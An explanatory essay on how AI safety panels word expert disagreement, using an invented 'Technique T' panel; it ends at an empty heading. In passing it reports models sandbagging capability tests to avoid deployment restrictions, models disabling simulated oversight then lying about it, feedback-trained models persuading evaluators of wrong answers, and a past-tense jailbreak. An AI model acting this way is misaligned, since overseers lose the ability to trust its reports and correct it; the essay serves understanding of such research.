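# How assessment bodies report expert disagreement on AI safety

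## What does it mean to say that experts disagree about AI safety?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the loss of human control. Most current work concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies, the developers, build the most capable models. They train these models on huge amounts of data instead of programming each behaviour, so they cannot fully predict what a finished model will do.

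Developers use alignment techniques, which are methods of training or design meant to make an AI system pursue the goals they intend. A well-known one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones rated highly. Governments have a large stake in whether such techniques work and will keep working as models become more capable, but they mostly lack the staff to work this out themselves, so they turn to experts.

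Experts usually give their views through an assessment body, which is a panel, institute or outside evaluator that reviews evidence and publishes a judgement but doesn't make the policy decision. International panels are the most formal kind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the first report from a standing panel whose mandate covers both scientific consensus and disagreement.

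Other bodies exist only for a meeting of a few days, at which experts argue over a draft and issue a joint statement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is one such statement. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing after more than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026.

Outside evaluators have a much narrower job, testing a particular model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on tasks that an AI system would need to master to copy itself onto new computers. Both did well on the tasks that involved obtaining computing power and less consistently on the others. Experts who disagree about a result like that mostly disagree about whether the test was any good, while those on an international panel may be disagreeing about models that nobody has built yet.

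### Uncertainty, disagreement and ignorance

Suppose a body writes that it "remains unclear" whether some technique will hold up. Quite different situations could lie behind the phrase.

The experts may share an uncertainty. They have all looked at the same evidence and reached roughly the same middling odds, like forecasters who agree on a 50% chance of rain. Bengio and colleagues describe the pace of AI progress up to 2030 this way. They consider it plausible that progress will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

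Experts may instead disagree, meaning that informed people reach different conclusions and hold them with some conviction. Economists disagree in this way about AI's effect on jobs. Some expect new kinds of work to make up for the jobs that AI removes, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Much of the dispute depends on whether they assume that AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people can.

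Ignorance is worse than either, because the experts do not know enough to list what could happen, let alone estimate how likely each outcome is. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers discovered that putting a request into the past tense could get around this training. A panel meeting before that discovery could have carefully estimated the odds of a dozen kinds of attack and left this one out because nobody had thought of it. *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, an essay from the STEPS Centre, a British research centre on science and policy, treats both ignorance and ambiguity as less tractable problems than uncertainty. Ambiguity is roughly the condition in which people cannot agree on how to frame the question.

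Shared uncertainty, disagreement and ignorance call for different remedies. More data should reduce shared uncertainty. It may do little to resolve a disagreement if the two camps interpret the same data using different assumptions, and the useful step is then to find the assumption that divides them. The best available response to ignorance is to search widely for surprises and leave a margin for any the search misses.

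Reports often fail to distinguish disagreement among experts from uncertainty. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and that others find them implausible. They then call loss of control "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". The likelihood is uncertain to a reader who has to weigh the two views, but the experts who hold either view may be confident in it.

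### What "works" has to mean

Some disagreement results only from how a question is worded. For example, "Does this alignment technique work?" has no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies which models it applies to, which failure it should prevent, how reliably it must do so, and how it will be tested.

Casper and Mindermann apply a related, long-standing engineering distinction to AI, between verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). A chatbot whose specification rewards pleasing the user could pass verification and still tell people whatever they want to hear. Two experts could then give opposite verdicts on the chatbot and both be correct,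 if one was verifying it and the other validating it.

Choosing a different model can also reverse the answer. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, so its safeguards are much easier to remove. A technique might therefore work on a model that runs only on a company's servers but fail on an identical one released to the public. Early evidence also suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in their training that reward unwanted behaviour. Even for the same model, results may depend heavily on the tools and memory that a developer attaches to it.

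Whether a safety technique works also depends on which failure it is meant to prevent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an effective way to teach a model helpful behaviour. But because it rewards human approval, it can make a model deceptive or sycophantic if pushed too far. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. So the technique reduces unhelpfulness, but it may do nothing to prevent false answers that sound right, or may even make that problem worse.

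Experts can talk past each other most easily about reliability, because no acceptable failure rate is stated and each expert assumes their own. According to the United Nations panel, over a billion people use conversational AI every week. If each person had one conversation a week, and a safeguard failed in one conversation out of a million, it would fail about a thousand times a week. That would be an excellent record if the failures were rude remarks, but it might be a disaster if they were instructions for making a biological weapon. Older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give comparable guarantees that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

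A simple experiment shows how much depends on the test. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to a place, and a test that left the coin where it was could not have revealed this. Today's models pose a further problem because they can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

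Some disputes disappear once the four blanks are filled in. Two experts may seem to disagree about whether a technique works when they are thinking of different cases. The one who says it works may have in mind today's chatbots and crude requests for harmful information, while the other is thinking of a future agent that can detect when it is being tested, and they may agree about both cases.

Other disputes remain, and some evidence from economics shows how persistent they can be. The United Nations panel cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters estimated how much AI would add to productivity in the United States. They also gave estimates under set scenarios, such as one of rapid AI progress. The vast majority of the disagreement lay within scenarios, between experts who were assuming the same future for the technology.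 They were divided over how labour markets would absorb AI, which the scenarios did not specify.

Alignment researchers probably have the same kind of dispute, though this exercise cannot show that directly. Two researchers might agree on the definition of success, the test and the results on current models, but disagree about whether those results will hold for more capable ones. Neither can settle the question with data from the more capable models, because those models do not exist yet.

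### The evidence dilemma

Governments must decide whether to act before such disputes are resolved, a choice that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

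The United Nations panel uses the same term but puts more emphasis on the danger of delay. It writes that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". The panel describes the problem with deciding now as thin scientific grounding, while the other version also includes the risk that a bad early measure can persist.

The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Major legislation typically takes years. If a law takes two years to pass and the trend continues, the systems it governs will by then handle tasks roughly 11 to 64 times as long as those handled by the systems that experts testified about when drafting began.

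Some of the evidence also exists already but is often available only to developers, who know what data they trained on and what went wrong during development. Apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Some disagreement among outside experts may arise simply because they have seen different evidence.

The panel judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to harder tests, methods for looking inside models and monitoring after release. These should help, but they take time, which is in short supply. Waiting for experts to agree is also a way of waiting for evidence. The wait could be longest for extreme risks, where the stakes are highest, because AI experts disagree most about them, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal for a leading machine-learning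 conference to organise expert consensus.

### Technique T and its panel

An invented case makes it easier to compare the ways of reporting disagreement. A government asks a panel of 20 experts whether Technique T, an alignment technique that has done well on current models, will work on the next generation. To define "work", the panel has agreed on which failure it means (a model hiding its own forbidden actions from the people overseeing it), what failure rate would count as success, and which test would measure it.

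Eight experts put the chance at 80%. Seven put it at 20%. The remaining five say 50%.

The average is 51.5% and the median is 50%. A panel on which all 20 experts said 50% would produce nearly the same figures, but its members would share an uncertainty. On the actual panel, 15 of the 20 experts are about 30 percentage points from the average. Of the five who answered 50%, some may have weighed the evidence and found it balanced, while others may have had no idea.

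The panel now has to report the 20 answers. It could use any of five common forms, and each would give a different one-line summary of the same answers.

| Form | What it is | How it might report the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus statement | A finding in the name of the whole group | "Technique T is promising but needs further study before anyone relies on it in the next generation of models." |
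| Confidence word | A term with a fixed, published meaning | "Technique T is about as likely as not to work on the next generation of models (low confidence)." |
| Minority note | A view that some members record apart from the main finding | "The panel cannot conclude that Technique T will work; eight members dissent and believe that it probably will." |
| Survey | A count of individual answers | "Eight experts put the chance at 80%, five at 50% and seven at 20%." |
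| List of open questions | The gaps that the evidence cannot yet fill | "Do the results for Technique T on current models carry over to more capable ones?" |

Each of these lines is honest, but the consensus statement and the open question could have been written, word for word, about the panel on which everybody said 50%. The phrase "low confidence" hints at a problem but doesn't show whether the evidence is weak or the experts are split. The minority note does reveal a split, but somebody had to decide which camp was the minority. The largest group has only eight of the 20 experts, so a different drafter could have based the main finding on the optimists' view and put the seven sceptics in the note. The survey gives the numbers but not the reasons behind them.

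Suppose the report reaches a developer that already uses Technique T and plans to rely on it for its next model. The company has a great deal of money at stake, and the STEPS Centre essay warns that interested parties have strong incentives to choose the assumptions that yield the number they want. The panel has not told the company whether T will work. What may the developer conclude?

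## What does a body claim when it reports a consensus?

What the developer may conclude depends partly on the kind of agreement the panel is reporting. "Consensus" has two common meanings, and the first describes the state of a whole field. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of genetically modified crops. Decades of work in toxicology, epidemiology and agricultural science led researchers to agree, without negotiation, that approved crops are no riskier to health than conventional ones, and bodies such as the World Health Organization endorsed that conclusion.

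"Consensus" can also mean that a committee settled on a text every member could accept by the publication deadline. A committee can do this even when researchers in the field agree on very little, either by including only the few points of agreement or by choosing wording loose enough to suit everyone.

Assessment bodies in AI safety mostly produce the committee kind of consensus, but readers can easily mistake it for the other kind. To avoid that mistake, readers need to know whose agreement the body sought and what it did when someone did not agree.

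### A chair who can overrule the nominees

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out unusually clear principles and procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2024, three months after governments launched the project at the Bletchley Park summit. Under these principles, a report should clearly state where expert consensus exists and acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". A report therefore has to explain why experts disagree as well as note that they do. Because the principle covers the wider community, the writers also have to find out what the field thinks, even where they agree among themselves.

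The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on the drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the nominees to a consensus on the text. If they can't, the chair decides. The chair also has the last word on the report's scope and wording, though nominees who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

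The chair has to seek the nominees' agreement but can publish without it. By contrast, at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Velasco and colleagues warn that this brings political negotiation into a scientific summary and may soften parts of it. No single government can hold up a sentence of the AI report in that way, but readers cannot infer from a sentence in the report that the nominees accepted it.

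It is unclear whether these rules still apply. The 2024 procedures covered only the two versions of the first report, published in May 2024 and January 2025, and called for a review before any later report. As of October 2025, the update log on the UK government's web page for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) rules listed only one change, a new list of panel members in July 2025. The second report came out in February 2026.

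The opening pages of the 2026 report describe an arrangement similar to that of 2024, when the chair alone had the final say over wording. Bengio and colleagues now write that the independent writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The nominees gave only technical feedback, which the writers took up where they thought it appropriate. It is hard to tell from this description whether the chair could still overrule the writers.

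The 2026 disclaimer goes further. The report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", of any particular individual in the writing and advisory groups, or of the governments that supported it. Taken literally, this means the report could contain a sentence that nobody involved believes, though that is very unlikely. Documents by dozens of authors often carry such disclaimers, because a specialist in cyberattacks can't vouch for the pages on labour markets. But given the disclaimer, it would be wrong to cite any particular sentence with the common phrase "More than 100 experts from 30 countries agree that...". It would be fair to say that a team led by Bengio, after outside review, judged that the evidence supports the sentence. The reviewers came from civil society and from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the writers were free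 to reject their suggestions.

### The United Nations panel's "broad consensus"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI started with far fewer rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General draws up a list of candidates and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country or employer. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and the panel must produce an annual summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The resolution contains nothing about consensus, disagreement or voting.

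Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations over the UN's AI panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recounts that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to devise their own rules of procedure, and they do not seem to have published any yet. In the climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of all the member states sets these rules.

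In its preliminary report of July 2026, the United Nations panel writes that it has a mandate "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements", but those words are the panel's own reading of its task. The reading is sensible, since nobody can summarise research honestly without mentioning the disputes in it. But it means that the panel set the standard by which critics later judged it.

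At the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), held in June, the co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, described how the panel's members worked. The members sorted themselves into seven working groups by subject, and everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say over the content. The whole panel met weekly. A small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions about the text, and any member could join its meetings. In their opening statements, neither co-chair mentioned how many members had to accept a finding before the panel included it.

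The disclaimer gives only a rough idea of how much the panel's members agree. The panel writes that the content represents "a broad consensus among its members", that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", and that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

Ressa made a stronger claim at a United Nations press conference on the day of publication, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that when 40 scientists from 40 different contexts have to agree, they build toward the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

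These accounts are inconsistent. If the report contains only what all 40 members agree on, then every member endorses every point and the disclaimer is unnecessary. If agreement was merely broad, some members may reject some of the points, perhaps because they find them too alarming, and the report is not a floor for those members. A centre differs from a floor because it lies above some people's level of concern and below others'.

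Restated as the chance that technique T will fail, the 20 experts' answers are 20% from eight, 50% from five and 80% from seven. A floor of concern would be "at least a 20% chance of failure", which all 20 could sign, although it is far below the 80% that seven of them estimate. The centre would be "about a 50% chance of failure", which 15 of the 20 think is wrong. A panel could call either statement a consensus, yet a government might allow a developer to rely on T after reading one and refuse after reading the other.

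### The co-chairs' own message

Bengio and Ressa also published their own message alongside the report. The United Nations (2026) calls the message "personal" in its press release, which separates it from the panel's findings. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, an article from the Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda, quotes the message's main passages.

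The co-chairs' message and the panel's executive summary cover much the same ground in different tones. The panel writes that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", while the co-chairs write that AI "is becoming a weapon and a tool of domination" and that "the sovereignty of most nations is at stake". On the wider danger, the panel writes that the gap between what AI can do and how well anyone can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", while the co-chairs write that the race for competitive advantage is "leading the world into risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated".

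So "could" and "may" have become "is". The co-chairs have also added a judgement, absent from the executive summary, that other people underestimate the risks.

It is reasonable to publish strong views separately, because readers can then see which claims come from two people and which from 40. The drawback here is that both people were more worried than the text they had helped to negotiate would suggest, and the package included no equivalent message from any member who thought the report exaggerated. Together with the talk of floors and ceilings, this gives the impression that every panel member who disagreed with the text thought it was too mild. Nobody outside the panel can check whether this is true.

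### The charge of smoothing

A week after the panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had presented "a smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document disagreement (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They expect 40 experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and think much of a scientific panel's value lies in showing where they do. They ask the panel to publish how it makes decisions when members disagree, what it does with minority positions and "what threshold constitutes consensus", along with meeting summaries and records of its deliberations.

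Tucker and colleagues are also uneasy about the choice of topics. They think the report gives prominence to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risk, and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth, which matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they argue that without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered judgement about importance or just who happened to be on the panel.

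Part of their case is weaker than it looks because they misquote the disclaimer. They give it as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that each of the 40 members rejects something in the report. The actual wording is only that members are not expected to endorse everything, which is compatible with very little dissent. The panel also reports some disputes in the field, including the one among economists over productivity.

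The objection is much stronger for disagreement among the 40 members themselves. The executive summary does not indicate where they disagreed, though Ressa made clear in her briefing to the General Assembly that they did. She spoke of "moments of hair-tearing frustration" and said that brilliance does not make agreement easy but "makes disagreement more precise". If so, the members had worked out exactly where they differed, which is what Tucker and colleagues wanted to read, and then left it out.

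In the panel's defense, it had little time. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 and wanted something by July, and Ressa estimated that the writing took about a month and a half. The first comprehensive report is not due until 2027. Bengio told the Assembly in June, before the criticism appeared, that the panel intended to refine its processes and might set up a way to consult outside experts. Even with both steps, readers would not know what "broad" means unless the panel also published a threshold.

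Bengio has defended keeping governments out of the AI panel's text. At the press conference he said that truth gets distorted when it mixes with people's preferences, and he pointed to the political wrangling over the climate panel's summary. According to the United Nations, the AI panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Excluding governments should prevent the kind of softening that Velasco and colleagues describe, but scientists can still soften a text themselves, and Ressa's remark about building toward the centre suggests that they did.

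### Agreeing on what to study

The Singapore Consensus claims agreement on a much easier matter than either of the other documents does. Casper, Mindermann and their co-writers started from research proposals in the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of research priorities. They sent a draft to a steering committee of 14 and to all the conference participants, and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. They aimed to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They describe no vote and no rule for dealing with objections that remained after the last round.

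The contributors took part as individuals. Their employers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which compete with one another and whose home governments are rivals. The writers still report a high level of agreement on research priorities.

They say this is because competitors often share an interest in safety research. Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share information about aviation safety, because a crash hurts them both. Similarly, an AI developer loses little by helping to work out how to measure a risk, and a serious accident at one AI company could turn the public against all of them.

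People can also endorse a research question without having any view about its answer. Suppose someone asks the 20 experts on Technique T whether researchers should test it on more capable models. The eight optimists say yes because they expect the tests to vindicate T, and the seven sceptics say yes because they expect the tests to expose it. This perfect consensus carries no information about whether T works. Topics often get onto lists of research priorities because experts still have doubts about them, so the developer would be misusing such a list if it told a regulator that T's inclusion showed the support of an international scientific consensus.

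The document also contains some claims about the world, which need more care. For instance, Casper and Mindermann describe "a broad expectation in the scientific community" that the ability to carry out cyberattacks at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model will spread and cause disruption within months. A reasonable expert could reject this forecast while accepting every research priority in the document. Yet the forecast appears under the same title and above the same list of contributors as the priorities, with no count of how many contributors share it.

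Where the three documents agree, it is partly because some of the same people helped to produce them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the United Nations panel and sat on the Singapore steering committee. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers to the Safety Report and also sat on the Singapore committee. Two more of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the United Nations panel. This overlap is natural, because the field has a limited number of senior people willing to do this work.

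### Would a vote be clearer?

Before the General Assembly settled the panel's design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a version with explicit voting rules. The three scholars wrote it for the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University's Martin School. Under their proposal, a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft an annual report, and a council of 40 member states would then review it.

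The two-thirds votes belong mainly to the states. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council's members, or 27 states, voted to amend a passage. If the council could not reach a consensus on the whole report, the same majority could approve it. A state that lost a vote could add a footnote of dissent. Morse and colleagues chose this over the climate panel's method because a body that reports every year can't wait for every government to be satisfied.

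The experts, by contrast, could approve their specialist working groups' reports by a two-thirds vote but would need consensus on the main report. To make that feasible, Morse and colleagues suggest a norm of including "all credible positions on an issue". Members could then agree that a view belongs in the report even if they think it is false. This is probably the most useful idea in the proposal, though someone still has to decide which positions are credible, and that decision could become a new way to hide a dispute.

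The General Assembly didn't create the council of states, so governments have less power over the panel's text than they would have had under the Oxford plan. A panel of scientists could still use the same two-thirds rule, and the example of Technique T gives some idea of how well the rule would serve them. Suppose the 20 experts vote on statements about the chance that T will work, and each accepts any statement compatible with their own estimate.

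| Rule | What the panel could publish about T's chance of working |
|---|---|
| Everyone must accept it | "Between 20% and 80%" |
| Two-thirds must accept it (14 votes) | "Between 20% and 80%" |
| A simple majority must accept it (11 votes) | "50%" |
| The chair decides after consultation | Whatever estimate the chair finds best supported |
| The panel agrees only on priorities | "Researchers should test T on more capable models" |

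The two-thirds rule is no better than unanimity here, since "at least 50%" gets 13 votes, one short, and "at most 50%" gets 12. Under simple majority both statements pass, which leaves exactly 50%, the answer only five experts gave. Changing the threshold can therefore turn an almost useless range into a precise figure that most of the panel rejects.

The advantage of voting is that it produces a count. If a body reports that "thirteen of 20 members put the chance at 50% or more", the government knows that seven did not. None of the published sentences in the table gives that information. A body could get most of this benefit without being bound by the result if it took a vote, published the numbers and left the wording to its chair.

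### What a consensus can leave out

A dispute is harder to spot when an assessment body leaves out the disputed part and reports a precise figure for the rest. Vague wording at least gives an alert reader a reason to be suspicious.

In the best-known case, the climate panel projected in 2007 that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of this century, across its main scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. Satellites had recently shown that some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had sped up as they slid into the ocean. Scientists did not know whether the acceleration would continue, and the ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce it. The panel therefore left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its range.

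In the summary for policymakers, the panel noted the exclusion beside the figures and stated that it knew too little about these effects to give an upper bound for sea-level rise. But 59 centimetres looked like an upper bound, and it looked like good news because the top of the range in the panel's previous report, from 2001, had been 88 centimetres. The two ranges were not directly comparable, and the ice sheets had become more worrying since 2001.

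In *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007), Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues accepted that consensus had been valuable in establishing that climate change was real. They argued that policymakers now also needed to hear about the more extreme possibilities that a consensus tends to leave out or play down.

The AI bodies also leave things out, mostly openly. The General Assembly barred its panel from considering military AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to risks from the most capable systems, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Casper and Mindermann exclude research on AI policy. A reader looking for information on military drones will soon notice that the United Nations panel doesn't cover them. The omission concerning ice sheets was harder to notice, because they belonged to a subject that the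 climate panel's figures appeared to cover.

The panel on Technique T could easily make the same kind of omission. Suppose it published the finding "T fails in 1% to 3% of tests, excluding tests that the model recognises as tests." All 20 experts could sign this, and it would be the most precise sentence in their report. But if the optimists and the sceptics differ over how a model behaves when it recognises a test, the finding leaves out their whole dispute, and the developer might well quote the failure rate without mentioning the exclusion.

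## How do the reports word disagreement about loss of control and safeguards?

Assessment bodies that mention a dispute usually give it only a sentence or two, so the wording matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report* is a good place to study this because each of its three editions has a section on loss of control that describes the same split among experts.

### Loss of control in three editions

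The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, May 2024) described three groups of experts: those who considered loss of control implausible, those who considered it likely, and those who considered it unlikely but severe enough to deserve consideration. The first full edition, published by the UK government in January 2025, kept the three groups but changed an adjective. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reduced the groups to two.

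| Edition | Groups of experts | Reason for the disagreement | Current systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | "implausible", "likely" or "low-likelihood" | No agreed method for assessing the likelihood | "no significant loss of control risk" |
| UK government, January 2025 | "implausible", "likely to occur" or "modest-likelihood" | Mixed evidence about what AI systems will be able to do and how they will use it | "not capable of undermining human control" |
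| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | "implausible" or "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" | Different views of future capabilities, behaviour and deployment | "early signs of relevant capabilities" |

Most readers would take "modest" to mean more than "low". If so, either the experts in that group had become more worried over eight months, or "modest" was a better description of the views they already held. The January 2025 text doesn't explain which. The passage cites no survey of the group and defines neither word.

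The report did include new evidence. Before OpenAI released its o1 model, it ran or commissioned tests for ten abilities that might help an AI system undermine human control. One outside research organisation concluded that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, which means pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. A reader could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk a little because of that result. But the report presents these results as findings about AI models, and never as the reason any expert had changed their mind.

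The change in 2026 matters more. The phrase "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity" mixes how likely the outcome is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of loss of control at 1% might well think it merits attention, because the possible outcomes include human extinction, and so would someone who puts it at 90%. The 2026 report no longer presents the experts who had considered loss of control likely as a separate group. Bengio and colleagues give no reason for merging the groups, and nothing in the section suggests that those experts had become less worried.

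Such a merger can hide the disagreement about technique T. The 20 experts put the chance that T will fail at 20%, 50% or 80%. Suppose the panel wrote that some experts consider failure implausible, while others view it as likely enough to merit attention. No one on the panel fits the first description, because even the lowest estimate is 20%, and all 20 experts might fit the second. Readers of the report would not learn that the experts' estimates differ by up to 60 percentage points.

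One argument for the 2026 wording is that the older version may have looked more exact than it was, since it neither gave the size of the groups nor defined its adjectives. Describing two vague groups is arguably more candid than describing three. Still, the 2026 report could have defined the adjectives and kept the most worried group.

The three editions don't reliably show how expert opinion changed, because the question changed too. The January 2025 edition defined loss of control as having no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 section defines it as regaining control being extremely costly or impossible, which is probably a stricter test. The January 2025 question was also limited to "the next several years", while the 2026 description of expert opinion has no time limit. An expert who thinks loss of control is implausible by 2030 but likely by 2100 could therefore belong to a different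 group in each edition without having changed their mind.

The writers are much more careful when describing the AI systems themselves. The last column of the table changes from no significant risk to early signs of the relevant abilities, and a reader can trace the change to particular tests. By 2026 the evidence included laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues add that models showing such behaviour typically failed in basic ways or were detected. They drew on evidence published before December 2025, so their verdict on "current" systems applies to the models of that time.

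The January 2025 edition contains one good example of an expert changing his mind, though about AI progress in general. After the writers had finished, OpenAI announced results for a newer model, o3. Bengio added a note about its breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning "that many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". A reader learns who held the old belief and what overturned it. A few sentences like that about loss of control would be useful.

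### Why the experts differ

The three editions also give different reasons for the disagreement. According to Bengio, it was hard to resolve in 2024 because there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of loss of control. The summary of the interim edition attributes different views about this and other future risks partly to different expectations about what steps society will take to limit them and how well those steps will work.

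This should worry a government that finds the optimists reassuring. Some optimists may hold their view because they expect governments to act. If a government reads that some experts consider loss of control implausible and decides to do nothing, it removes a reason those experts may have had for their optimism. The same problem arises in the 2026 edition, where sceptics argue either that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The second argument only works if somebody builds the monitoring and keeps it running.

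Bengio and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement about loss of control to differing views on future capabilities, "behavioural propensities" (what a model tends to do with its abilities) and deployment. This is accurate but too broad to be much help, because they think the same three factors determine whether loss of control happens at all.

The most useful sentences on this subject are probably two in the UK government's January 2025 edition. They state that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that systems will gain the abilities needed for loss of control within several years, but that this is unlikely if progress is slower. From this, policymakers know to watch the pace of progress. The 2026 section on loss of control has no equivalent, even though another year of evidence about that pace was available.

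### Whether safeguards work

The writers seldom mention opposing groups of experts when they discuss safeguards. They mostly state outright what safeguards can't do. In 2024 Bengio wrote that "no currently known method provides strong assurances or guarantees against harm" from general-purpose AI. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that technical safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts".

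Hardly anyone would dispute either statement. "Not reliably in all contexts" is true of a safeguard that fails only in one rarely used language and of one that fails every day. An expert who thinks today's safeguards are good enough for today's models could agree with the 2026 sentence, and so could one who thinks they are nearly useless. They disagree about whether imperfect safeguards are sufficient, which the sentence doesn't address.

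Some of that dispute probably concerns how safeguards combine. Bengio and colleagues describe "defence-in-depth", in which a developer trains a model to behave safely, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors how people use it. Suppose each of three layers misses one harmful output in ten. If the layers fail independently, one harmful output in a thousand gets past all of them. If they all miss the same outputs, one in ten does. So two experts could agree on how often each layer fails and still differ a hundredfold on how often the whole system fails. The 2026 section on technical safeguards includes no estimate of how often the layers fail together.

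That section includes a graph of how often one type of attack succeeded against models released between May 2024 and August 2025, using figures from AI developers. According to the caption, the success rate "has been falling over time, but remains relatively high". This wording can support either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading. Readers would need to know what rate the writers consider acceptable before deciding whether the decline or the current level matters more.

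The January 2025 report better handled the narrower question of whether giving AI systems the right objective will become easier or harder as they become more capable. It called the evidence mixed and set out both sides. Giving systems the right objective may become harder because people struggle to judge work on complex tasks, and because more capable systems are better at finding behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. On the other hand, human feedback had already greatly reduced some kinds of unwanted output, and there was some evidence that AI tools could help people give faster or more accurate feedback. Readers can therefore see which of these findings would have to change for the evidence to favour one side.

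In the matching passage from 2026, Bengio and colleagues start with a similar admission, that it "remains unclear" whether existing research on misalignment will suffice. The next two sentences both give grounds for pessimism. The report lists some promising research directions a few pages later, but anyone who reads only this passage will learn why experts might be worried and not why others might be hopeful.

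The United Nations panel is blunter, stating in its executive summary that "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." It adds that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. The summary doesn't mention the experts who consider loss of control implausible.

The panel does not strictly contradict those experts. Someone can accept that reliable methods are lacking today and still believe that AI systems will never become capable enough to need them, or that researchers will develop them in time. But a minister who read only the panel's summary would probably conclude that experts are all alarmed, while one who read only the 2026 Safety Report would conclude that they disagree. The two documents came out five months apart, and Bengio led one and co-led the other.

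### Four ways to write that experts disagree

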